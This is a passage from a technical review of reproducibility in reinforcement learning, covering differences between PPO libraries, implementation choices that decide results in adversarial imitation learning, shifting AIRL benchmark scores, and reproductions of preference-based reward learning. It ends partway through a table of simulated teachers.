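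These studies mostly used code from OpenAI Baselines and its contemporaries. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) checked whether newer libraries give the same results. They used differential testing, an established way to test software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. The tester gives the same input to two programs meant to do the same thing. If the outputs differ, the programs aren't equivalent, and the tester looks for the reason in the code.

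Reinforcement learning needs an adapted version, because even one program gives different outputs from run to run. Hundal and colleagues treated the hyperparameters as the input and the distribution of scores over repeated runs as the output. They tested PPO from OpenAI Baselines, which is the original implementation, and from four actively maintained libraries: Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Each implementation played 56 Atari games with the same hyperparameters and five runs per game, which makes 1,400 runs in all. For each run they calculated

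(agent's score − random play's score) / (human tester's score − random play's score),

and called the result superhuman if it was above 1.

Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines were superhuman in half of their runs, and RLlib and Tianshou in less than 15%. The three stronger implementations were about equal when Hundal and colleagues pooled all the games, but in nine individual games their scores differed significantly. These are the mean scores for four of the nine; the last column is for OpenAI's code with a lower limit on episode length:

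| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | OpenAI Baselines | OpenAI Baselines, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| ChopperCommand | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

None of the three was consistently the best. Stable-Baselines3 had the highest score in Zaxxon and by far the lowest in Gopher. Some of the nine differences may be due to chance, since 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives even if the implementations were identical. The differences in four games (Atlantis, ChopperCommand, DoubleDunk and Krull) remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

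Hundal and colleagues then looked for causes by reading the code, removing one difference at a time and training again. OpenAI's code used an older version of the game interface, which let episodes run past 108,000 frames, while the other two libraries stopped them there. With the same limit, the differences in three of the nine games (Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis) were no longer significant. The libraries also clipped gradients differently, and OpenAI's averaged them over several processes, but removing these differences did not change the results.

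The discrepancies in six games remained unexplained. When told of the problem, the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more differences, one in value clipping and one in the handling of episodes that run out of time. Either could explain some of the six discrepancies, but Hundal and colleagues don't report testing them.

The larger gap, between the three strong implementations and the two weak ones, had a more mundane cause in at least one case. Tianshou's developers traced their library's low scores to a misleading code example in its repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, as many users would. A misleading example can therefore give newcomers poor results even if the algorithm's code is correct. Hundal and colleagues may also have misconfigured RLlib's PPO, since its developers had not responded about it by the time of the paper.

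Other recent work has found similar differences between implementations. In many Atari games the player has several lives, and a library can end the training episode when the player loses a life or when the game ends. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that this choice can greatly change DQN's scores. By default, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode at the first lost life, while Gymnasium (a widely used collection of environments) and Google's library Dopamine do not. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports unnecessary code differences between algorithms and the direct successors that researchers compare them with.

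### Can a change of code reverse a conclusion?

Scores can change without changing a paper's conclusions. To test a conclusion, Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, a paper with more than 300 citations that recommended hyperparameters for DDPG. On HalfCheetah, the original study found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units beat smaller ones, that leaving rewards unscaled beat scaling them, and that batches of 128 samples beat batches of 32 or 64. Hundal and colleagues kept the settings but replaced the DDPG code with the Stable-Baselines3 version.

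Only the finding about batch size held up. The 400–300 network did no better than one with two layers of 100 units, and no reward scale was better than the others. Hundal and colleagues use the word "flipped", which is a little strong, since in both cases a clear winner became a tie. Following the original advice on these two points would have made no difference to a researcher using Stable-Baselines3.

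Chance may also have contributed. Hundal and colleagues trained five agents per setting. Colas and colleagues calculated a 51% risk of missing a large difference with the same algorithm, robot and number of seeds. Hundal and colleagues used a different statistical criterion, so the 51% doesn't apply exactly, but a tie after five runs is weak evidence that two settings are equally good. Twenty runs per setting with both the old and the new code would give a much clearer answer.

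Tuning the baseline properly can also reverse a conclusion. Castro recalls that SimPLe, a method for learning Atari games from little data, was reported to outperform an older method, Rainbow. Another group then tuned Rainbow for that setting and found it significantly stronger.

### How often do papers treat implementations as interchangeable?

Hundal and colleagues searched the 5,449 papers that the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML accepted in 2023. They used a program to select those with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries. Of these, ten NeurIPS papers and six ICML papers assumed that implementations were interchangeable. Seven papers from other venues brought the total to 23 papers, dated from 2017 to 2024.

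They counted a paper if it used an implementation other than the original, or if it used two implementations of one algorithm in different parts of the same experiment. The first practice can be harmless if the new method and the baseline share the same code, since both then have the same quirks. The second is much more serious. For example, one study of wireless networks used one implementation of the algorithm SAC for a single agent and another for several agents, then compared the results. The differences it found were small enough that changing the SAC code could have reversed them.

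The 23 papers show that the practice occurs in papers at leading conferences, but not how common it is. Estimating its frequency would require counting the papers that could have made the assumption and didn't. The search also missed any paper that named only one library. Apart from the DDPG study, Hundal and colleagues did not rerun these papers' experiments, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

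### From known rewards to learned ones

All of these experiments used rewards that a programmer had written, nearly always for simulated robots or Atari games. They covered few algorithms, mainly TRPO, PPO, DDPG and DQN. The general finding that undocumented code can matter as much as the published algorithm very likely extends to reward learning, because methods such as GAIL and RLHF use these same algorithms, but the effects may differ in size.

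Reward scaling, for example, divides rewards by a running standard deviation. When the reward function is fixed, that standard deviation changes only because the policy does. In GAIL, the reward function also changes as the discriminator trains, so the code would divide new rewards by a standard deviation computed partly from old ones. This could make scaling more or less useful, and only experiments can settle which. A separate large study has since tested such choices for imitation learning. Some of the nine optimizations have no obvious equivalent in language models, since a prompt has no sensor readings to normalise.

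## Which implementation details decide results in imitation learning?

GAIL and AIRL train their policies with PPO or a similar algorithm, so they inherit its undocumented choices. The programmer must also pick a formula that turns D, the discriminator's probability that behaviour is the expert's, into a reward. In many tasks, the programmer must also decide what reward the learner receives after an episode ends early, for example because a simulated robot fell over. In one experiment, this decision was enough to give a policy a third of the expert's return without any demonstrations.

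### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Researchers have mainly compared three formulas:

- −ln(1 − D), the original GAIL reward, which is always positive;
- ln D, which is always negative;
- ln D − ln(1 − D), the AIRL reward, which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

All three rise with D, so they agree on which of two actions looks more like the expert's. The sign matters when the length of an episode depends on what the learner does. Suppose an untrained discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls:

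| Reward | Each step | Surviving all 1,000 steps | Falling at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | +0.69 | +693 | +35 |
| ln D | −0.69 | −693 | −35 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the GAIL reward, the policy learns to stay upright as long as it can. With ln D as the reward, it learns to fall at once, because falling ends the penalty. The AIRL reward favors neither behavior. The policy has not learned anything from an expert in any of these cases.

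The AIRL reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), is zero only when the discriminator's output D is 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that early in training the discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from the expert, so D is low whatever the learner does. At D = 0.1 the reward is ln 0.1 − ln 0.9 ≈ −2.2 per step, and learners commonly end the episode early to avoid this penalty.

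Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a policy on Hopper, the one-legged robot, using the GAIL reward with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, as if it were untrained. The policy achieved a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. A good GAIL score on Hopper is therefore poor evidence that the discriminator has learned anything. The experiment covers only one robot, in a task that gives a bonus for survival, so it doesn't show that the reward formula accounts for a third of GAIL's performance on other tasks.

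The always-positive reward does harm in a task that the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the learner's, so the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for it, which gives a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but a quarter of the learner's, so D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, which gives a reward of 1.10. Moving back gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the learner does better by taking the detour even when the discriminator is perfect.

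The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. With the GAIL reward and 600 human demonstrations, the arm completely failed to learn the task.

### Absorbing states

The bias arises because the code implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Ending an episode therefore gives a lower return than continuing if the reward at every step is positive, and a higher return if it is negative.

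Kostrikov and colleagues use the discriminator to set the reward for ending an episode. Their code adds an absorbing state, which the learner enters when the episode ends and can never leave. An extra input is 1 in this state and 0 in all others. The code adds the state to both the expert's demonstrations and the learner's rollouts, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. In the example with D = 0.5 everywhere, a robot that falls at step 50 now also collects 0.69 for each of the other 950 steps, for a total of 693, the same as a robot that stays upright. After some training, the value of the absorbing state depends on how often the expert reaches it.

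Even this fix can go wrong when a programmer implements it from the equations alone. An absorbing state that gives a reward of r at every step forever is worth γr / (1 − γ) after discounting, so a programmer could add that number to the last reward. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable than letting the learner estimate the value step by step. With the step-by-step version, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

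*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises two objections to the absorbing-state design of Kostrikov and colleagues. First, learning can suffer when a task has several endings and only some count as success. In the Kostrikov design, every input except the one marking the absorbing state is zero, so the state looks the same whether the robot finished the job or dropped the block. Second, the paper reports that a version with absorbing states needed more experience than plain GAIL. That test used an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's rollouts, while Kostrikov and colleagues used an off-policy one, which also reuses old rollouts.

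A deeper objection is that absorbing states remove the bias but leave an information leak. According to the documentation of the *imitation* library, someone designed each task's stopping rule by hand with the goal in mind. CartPole episodes stop at failure, when the pole falls, while MountainCar episodes stop at success, when the car reaches the summit. A learner can solve either task by learning only whether it is good or bad for the episode to continue. With absorbing states, a discriminator can learn this from how the expert's episodes end, whichever formula it uses. All algorithms then exploit the leak equally, which makes comparisons between them fairer, but a high score is still weak evidence of how an algorithm would perform on tasks without such a helpful stopping rule.

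### A rule in the code

For this reason, the *imitation* library by default stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the preference method of Christiano and colleagues on a task whose episodes vary in length. Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from individual steps and can't exploit episode length.

Users can override the check by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The developers don't officially support this and won't tune the algorithms for it, because better scores with variable horizons "would not represent real progress". They list some legitimate uses, including research on the bias itself and tasks whose stopping rule is trivial compared with the goal, such as a robot having to solve a Rubik's Cube in an episode that ends if the robot falls over.

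This is an unusually strong position for a library. Most of the standard simulated robot tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, end an episode when the robot falls, so a researcher who wants to compare with published scores on them has to switch the check off. HalfCheetah and Swimmer are exceptions because their episodes never end early. The alternative to switching off the check is to use new versions of the tasks, which the same Berkeley centre supplies in a package called *seals*. Gleave and colleagues write that in these versions a fallen robot stays down until the fixed time limit, and the learner always sees the robot's position.

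The package also gives Atari games a constant length, but HumanCompatibleAI, the centre's GitHub account, warns that most of these games display the score on the screen. A reward learner could use the score instead of inferring what the player wants. A later fix, listed in HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, masks the score in seven games.

### What small diagnostic tasks revealed

The library's documentation also warns that termination bias can create illusory differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Freire and colleagues had already found such a difference with DERAIL, their set of diagnostic tasks. In two of the tasks, the learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in EarlyTerm+, where the learner should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, where it should end the episode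 immediately.

DERAIL tested three versions of GAIL, from *imitation*, Stable Baselines and Justin Fu's AIRL code, and averaged the results over 15 seeds. The first two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+, where the agent should keep the episode going, but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, where it should end the episode early. Fu's version succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher comparing a new method with "GAIL" on Hopper could therefore get a baseline biased towards staying upright or towards falling over, depending on which repository they downloaded.

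The implementations also differed in ways unrelated to termination. In the Parabola task, the learner moves sideways at a constant speed and must adjust its height to follow a random curve. AIRL from *imitation* came close to the expert on this task, while Fu's AIRL code did worse than random. Stable Baselines' GAIL had clearly lower returns than the other two versions on four tasks, including Parabola and one that mixes the useful inputs with random numbers.

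Small tasks like these run quickly enough for many seeds, and each isolates a single weakness, so a failure suggests where to look. On Hopper, a survival bias and good imitation would produce the same high score. But a flaw exposed by a three-state task may hardly matter on a realistic one. Freire and colleagues also belonged largely to the group that wrote *imitation*, though they reported that its GAIL failed one of the two termination tests.

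### Half a million agents

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) measures the effects of such choices on realistic tasks. The team implemented more than 50 of them in one codebase at Google and trained over 500,000 agents. The design follows the PPO study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, and several researchers worked on both.

They used ten tasks. Five were the usual simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and the harder Humanoid), with demonstrations from a trained agent. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer in a nail. Each of these three activities had a version with demonstrations from a trained agent, and the door and hammer also had a version with demonstrations from a human operator. Each task came with 11 demonstrations.

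In the first round, they drew random settings for 57 choices at once and trained more than 120,000 agents. They then discarded the options that were clearly worse and trained over 250,000 more agents with random settings for 43 choices. They trained the rest in follow-up experiments. They scored each agent by its average return at ten points during training, so an agent that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level later.

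To judge an option such as "use PPO", the study took all the agents that had it and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. This is roughly the best score a researcher would get by fixing that option and trying 13 random settings of everything else, since the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about one half. If an option works only in combination with another, random sampling will usually include some agents that have both, whereas changing one setting at a time can miss the combination.

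**Termination.** Five tasks, half of the total, had episodes of variable length, and in all of them longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these tasks, −ln(1 − D) performed much better than the other reward formulas without absorbing states, but adding absorbing states removed its advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias of the reward rather than from imitation, so the effect Kostrikov and colleagues found on Hopper extends to other robots.

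With absorbing states, the AIRL reward performed best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and ln D was only marginally worse. A fourth formula, from a method called FAIRL, was dropped after the first round because it did far worse than the others. Its exponential term can produce extremely large rewards.

**Observation normalisation.** Normalising observations often affected results more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It greatly improved results on some tasks and damaged them on others. The programmer can calculate the mean and variance once from the demonstrations or update them as the policy trains, and the better choice also depended on the task. Any default a library picks will therefore favour some tasks over others.

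If the discriminator is too accurate, the policy has little to learn from, so most implementations include a regulariser to limit the discriminator's accuracy. Researchers designed several for adversarial training, such as the gradient penalty, which penalises the discriminator when its output changes too sharply. Blondé and colleagues concluded that this penalty was necessary with off-policy algorithms.

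Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the network can amplify its input, was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, two textbook techniques they had never seen anyone use in adversarial imitation learning, did as well as the gradient penalty. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, they got excellent results with no regulariser.

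An interaction between regularisation and the discriminator's learning rate may explain the disagreement, because Blondé and colleagues used a single configuration. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Most of the regularised discriminators were not very sensitive to this setting. A researcher who tests an unregularised discriminator at an ordinary learning rate will therefore see it fail and conclude that regularisation is essential.

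Fu's method, AIRL, adds two terms to the discriminator. One makes the discriminator depend on the current policy's probabilities, and it significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with the off-policy algorithm SAC. The other made little difference. Orsini and colleagues note that Fu introduced these terms to recover a reusable reward, which their own experiments did not test. An implementation without the terms may therefore imitate better but fail to recover such a reward.

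The off-policy algorithms all learned from much less experience than PPO. This matters for shared baselines because the 2022 AIRL benchmarks in *imitation* used PPO.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

The results above come mostly from demonstrations by trained agents, which are cheap and which most papers use. On the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues could swap them for human demonstrations and keep everything else the same. Several rankings changed:

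| Choice | Demonstrations from a trained agent | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Showing the discriminator the expert's actions | usually helps | hurts |
| Discriminator | size matters little | smaller and slower-learning is better |
| Regularisers | helpful | more important |

They suggest an explanation for the change of formula. If the discriminator is optimal, maximising each reward minimises a different measure of distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. For the AIRL reward, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner visits any state the expert never visits. For −ln(1 − D), it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded. A learner that can't match the human exactly would then do better with the bounded measure.

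In these two tasks the learner couldn't match the human exactly, because it always had to act for 200 steps, while the human operators decided when they had finished and so produced demonstrations of varying length. Some of the hammer demonstrations also had low returns and may have been failures. The reversal could therefore reflect quirks of two datasets rather than a general difference between people and trained agents. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from two environments, but two are enough to show that a ranking from synthetic demonstrations doesn't always carry over to human ones.

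### Equal tuning and a reversed recommendation

Orsini and colleagues compared variants of adversarial imitation with each other. The first version of *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) advised researchers to consider non-adversarial methods as baselines instead. Arulkumaran and Lillrank had rewritten several algorithms in one codebase, with PPO as the common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tuned each with 20 trials. They tested them with five seeds on robots in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. GMMIL, which needs no trained discriminator, performed best.

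They rewrote the paper in 2023, and the recommendation changed. In the new version, Arulkumaran and Lillrank replaced PPO with SAC and moved to MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the standard robot tasks. They took demonstrations from D4RL, a public dataset, and added absorbing states to all the methods that learn from a reward. Each algorithm got 30 tuning trials for each number of demonstrations, followed by ten seeds with the best settings. These are the returns on Ant, averaged over the middle half of the runs:

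| Method | Source of the reward | 5 demonstrations | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | a trained discriminator | 5439 | 5368 | 5558 |
| PWIL | distance from the expert's states and actions | 3168 | 5133 | 5040 |
| AdRIL | fixed values for expert, current and older data | 1192 | 116 | 5246 |
| Behavioural cloning | none | 588 | 2179 | 4698 |
| GMMIL | similarity to the expert's data minus similarity to the learner's | 575 | 590 | −8 |
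| RED | how familiar the behaviour looks to a network trained on expert data | −91 | 6 | 284 |
| DRIL | agreement among several cloned policies | −89 | −319 | 1078 |

GAIL, which the first version had advised against, was now the most robust method and had the highest return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with any number of demonstrations. GMMIL failed, although it had performed best earlier.

So much changed between the versions that the reversal can't be attributed to any one cause with certainty, but Arulkumaran and Lillrank report a strong clue. GMMIL, RED and DRIL were originally on-policy methods, and the two researchers got them to work in that form in an early version of the codebase. Despite considerable effort, they couldn't get the off-policy versions to work, and they suspect a fundamental problem with the conversion. The bottom three rows are therefore evidence against the off-policy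 versions, not the published methods. The learned reward rose during training in the failed runs, as one would expect in a successful run, so it couldn't be used to detect the failures.

Every method had the same number of tuning trials, but the tuning was not fully equal. Arulkumaran and Lillrank took many of GAIL's options from the study by Orsini and colleagues, so GAIL also benefited from that study's half a million agents. They also chose each method's settings by its result on whichever of the four robots it did worst on, which penalises a method that needs different settings for different robots. With five demonstrations, AdRIL had the best return of all on Hopper (3584) and almost none on HalfCheetah (37).

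Both this study and that of Orsini and colleagues also chose settings using the true reward. Someone who uses imitation learning because nobody can write down a reward can't tune this way. The results show how well these methods can perform when tuned with the true reward. Without it, a method with many sensitive settings, like GAIL, probably loses more performance than a simple one.

### Why behavioural cloning looks weak in some papers

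The table also shows that how far behavioural cloning falls behind GAIL depends very much on the number of demonstrations. On Ant, its return was about a tenth of GAIL's with five demonstrations and 85% of GAIL's with 25. With 25 demonstrations on Walker2d, it reached 4956, compared with GAIL's 5056, but on HalfCheetah it still reached only half of GAIL's return.

Many papers make behavioral cloning look worse by subsampling the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon did this in the GAIL paper. Kostrikov and colleagues followed them by keeping one step in 20, and Orsini and colleagues did the same. This reduces four demonstrations of 1,000 steps each from 4,000 training examples to 200. Kostrikov and colleagues say they subsample to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL on full demonstrations. Arulkumaran and Lillrank object that collecting a demonstration is the expensive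 part in practice, so nobody would throw away 95% of it. They also note that readers can easily miss such a detail in an appendix.

A weakness of cloning is that a small error takes the robot to a state that the expert never visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. In *The Pitfalls Of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this can happen even in stable systems with a smooth, deterministic expert. If the imitator is also smooth and deterministic, its error when performing the task can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The theorem covers methods that learn only from the expert's data, so it doesn't apply to GAIL, which also practises in the environment. Cloning's good scores on the standard robots don't contradict the theorem, but they aren't good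 evidence that cloning will work on tasks that are longer or tolerate less error.

### The case of AIRL on Ant

A baseline can also change within a single library. In their 2022 paper, Gleave and colleagues reported that AIRL in *imitation* performed close to random on Ant. In imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, a later set of results, AIRL almost matches the expert. On HalfCheetah it went the other way:

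| | Ant, 2022 | Ant, later | HalfCheetah, 2022 | HalfCheetah, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL's return | −110 | 2486 | 3444 | 938 |
| Expert's return | 2408 | about 2540 | 3465 | about 1660 |
| AIRL's normalised score | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Version of the *seals* task | v0 | v1 | v0 | v1 |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The normalised score is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert. For Ant in 2022, the random policy earned −356 and the expert 2408, so a return of −110 gives a score of (−110 + 356) / (2408 + 356) ≈ 0.09. The later summary doesn't list the expert's returns, but one can estimate them from the raw and normalised scores.

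Suppose a new method matched the expert on Ant. It would beat AIRL by about 2,500 points with the 2022 results as the baseline, but by about 50 with the later results. A paper could accurately describe either baseline as AIRL from the *imitation* library.

Luck can't plausibly explain the change on Ant. *Document running the entire benchmarking suite*, a proposed change to imitation's code, lists returns of 123, 19, 0, −314 and −378 for the five runs from 2022. The best of these has a normalised score of only 0.17. The ten later runs averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so none can have scored below about 0.4. Every later run therefore beat every earlier one, which would have a 1 in 3,003 chance if only the seeds had changed.

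On HalfCheetah, the apparent decline could be due to a few more bad seeds. Four of the five runs in 2022 matched or beat the expert, but the fifth had a return of 1674, less than half the expert's. The later runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Welch's t-test on the two sets of normalised scores gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The paper reported AIRL's HalfCheetah return as 3444 with a 95% interval of ±189. The five individual returns have the same mean, but the usual calculation from them gives an interval of about ±1,300. For Ant, it gives ±275 instead of the reported ±37. Whatever the published intervals measured, they greatly understate how much the results varied from seed to seed.

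The expert returns used to normalise scores also changed. The expert's return fell by half on HalfCheetah and from 2631 to about 204 on Hopper. AIRL's raw return on Hopper dropped almost as far, from 2675 to 184, but its normalised score fell only from about 1.02 to 0.92. Either the tasks gave different rewards or the experts were much weaker, and the benchmark summary doesn't specify which. The *imitation* library's first stable release, in October 2023, included benchmark results and a move to Gymnasium, and *seals* made the same move. On Ant, the expert's return barely changed, so a change in normalisation can't explain AIRL's improvement there.

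Nothing in the release notes or the discussion of either change identifies what caused the improvement. The stable release advertised "tuned hyperparameters", but the record doesn't support better tuning as the explanation. The developer taufeeque9 (2023) added the tuned settings in *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning*, and according to its description, the first draft of the paper had already used them. The settings may have changed again before the later benchmark, or a bug fix or a change in the task may have made the old ones work.

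The later result weakens one explanation from the 2022 paper. Fu's paper had reported good results for AIRL on Ant, and Wizwand's *Imitation Learning on Ant*, a listing of published scores, gives 1239 for AIRL and 1538 for the expert. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that Fu had used a customised Ant while they used the standard robot. But the later benchmark also used a *seals* version of the standard robot, and AIRL succeeded. If the standard Ant was the obstacle in 2022, something about the new version must have removed it.

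Even the library's contributors had trouble confirming their own figures. While documenting how to rerun the benchmark, one of them found that the results of a trial run differed significantly from those in the paper. A day later, another run on Ant gave a mean of 1794, compared with 1953 in the paper (apparently for behavioural cloning), a difference that was not significant (p = 0.20). The contributor took this as a reason to rerun everything.

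To find the cause of AIRL's improvement, someone would have to run the 2022 code and settings on the new version of Ant, and the later code and settings on the old version, with perhaps ten seeds each. If the old code succeeds on the new Ant, the task made the difference, and if the new code succeeds on the old Ant, the code or settings did. These tests get harder to run as the software ages. Farama, which maintains Gymnasium, has since released another version of the standard robots with further bug fixes, described in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, so comparing scores on "Ant" now requires knowing which version each score came from.

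## Have results on learning rewards from preferences held up in games and simulated robots?

The preference method in the *imitation* library comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 experiment was the starting point for most of the work described here. Their central result, that an agent can learn from a few hundred comparisons, has held up where others have tested it. But those tests mostly used simulated judges and related code. Also, on some popular datasets, a constant reward does as well as a learned one.

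### The 2017 experiment

The method collects comparisons, trains the policy and trains the reward model at the same time. The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The code rescales the networks' outputs and averages them. To choose queries, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions differ most.

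Christiano and colleagues tested learning rewards from preferences on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robot tasks. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while those with a simulated judge are averages of five runs for robots and three for games.

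Anyone who reimplements the method has to settle details like these, most of which are in the paper's appendix:

| Detail | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 25 steps (1.7 seconds) |
| Standard deviation of rescaled rewards | 1 | 0.05 |
| Comparisons from an untrained policy | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Query rate after T million frames | proportional to 2/(T + 2) | proportional to 5/(T + 5) |
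| Assumed share of random answers | 10% | 10% |
| Early end of an episode | replaced by a penalty | hidden from the agent |

The last row deals with the leak described in the previous section, where a task's stopping rule gives away its goal.

Some of these settings depend on others. For example, the agent gets an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably. If a programmer rescaled the Atari rewards to a standard deviation of 1 without changing the bonus, the bonus would be 20 times weaker relative to the reward. The Atari instructions also seem to conflict. According to one passage of the appendix, lost lives are hidden from the agent, but another passage lists the standard setting that ends an episode when a life is lost.

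The paper's own tests show that some design choices matter a great deal. When the experimenters collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. Comparing single steps worked much worse than comparing clips. Choosing queries by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks.

### Eight months to reproduce it

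Matthew Rahtz reimplemented the method as a side project and described the experience in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took about eight and cost about $850 in rented computing. Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

Rahtz lost a couple of months to one bug because the code normalised the images for the policy but not for the reward model. Another bug involved dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The code switched off different parts for the two clips in a pair, so the reward model didn't score them in the same way. Correcting this broke training completely. In both cases, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences looked fine even though a policy couldn't learn from the reward.

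Results also varied by chance from run to run. On the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings that had succeeded once did so again in only one of three reruns.

According to Rahtz's code page, *learning from human preferences*, the reproduction eventually worked on the dot task and Pong with simulated preferences, and on driving level with other cars in Enduro with human preferences. The dot task wasn't in the original paper, so the reproduction covers two of that paper's seven games and none of its simulated robots. It also isn't entirely independent, because its reinforcement learning code is based on OpenAI Baselines.

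It worked without the ensemble, the declining query rate or the assumption of 10% random answers. Those features are therefore unnecessary for these tasks, though they may still help on harder ones. Rahtz left out the last one because it wasn't clear how to implement it in a way that would affect the gradients. It can affect them considerably. If P is the probability that the reward model gave to the clip the human chose, the ordinary loss pushes the two scores apart with a force of 1 − P. With the assumption, the loss becomes −log(0.9P + 0.05), and the force is

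0.9 · P · (1 − P) / (0.9P + 0.05).

When the model gives the person's answer a probability of only 0.01, the gradient drops from 0.99 to about 0.15, so a single careless click distorts the learned reward much less.

### PEBBLE and B-Pref

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed *PEBBLE* to reduce the number of comparisons needed. The agent first explores without task reward, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. It then learns with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that reuses old experience. The rewards stored with that experience come from outdated versions of the reward model, so the code recomputes all of them whenever the reward model changes.

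The PEBBLE paper used a PPO reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method as its baseline. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. The baseline, with up to 2,100 comparisons, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to the baseline improved it on two of the three tasks, so some of PEBBLE's advantage came from a step that any preference method could use.

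Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a public benchmark, *B-Pref*, with code for both methods. The PPO version uses Stable-Baselines3. They gave both methods the exploration phase and the same way of choosing queries, and tuned each separately for every task. PEBBLE still won most of the tests, with ten runs each. This is better evidence for PEBBLE than the original comparison, although two of the method's three inventors also led the benchmark.

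The benchmark also weakened the case for some details of the 2017 method. Making more queries early or late worked about as well as making them at a constant rate. Choosing queries by uncertainty helped on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, but the PEBBLE paper reports no extra gain on two simpler robots. Together with Rahtz's experience and the original tests, these results suggest that the benefit of choosing queries by uncertainty depends on the task.

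### What simulated teachers assume

B-Pref replaces the human with a program that knows the true reward and answers by the Bradley–Terry formula with two added settings, β and γ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (R(B) − R(A)))),

where R is the sum of the true rewards over a clip, with a reward k steps before the end multiplied by γᵏ. A large β makes the teacher consistent, and β = 0 makes it answer at random. There are six standard teachers:

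| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | draws its answer from the formula with β = 1 |
| Mistake | answers like Oracle, then flips 10% of the answers |
| Skip | discards the question if both totals are low |
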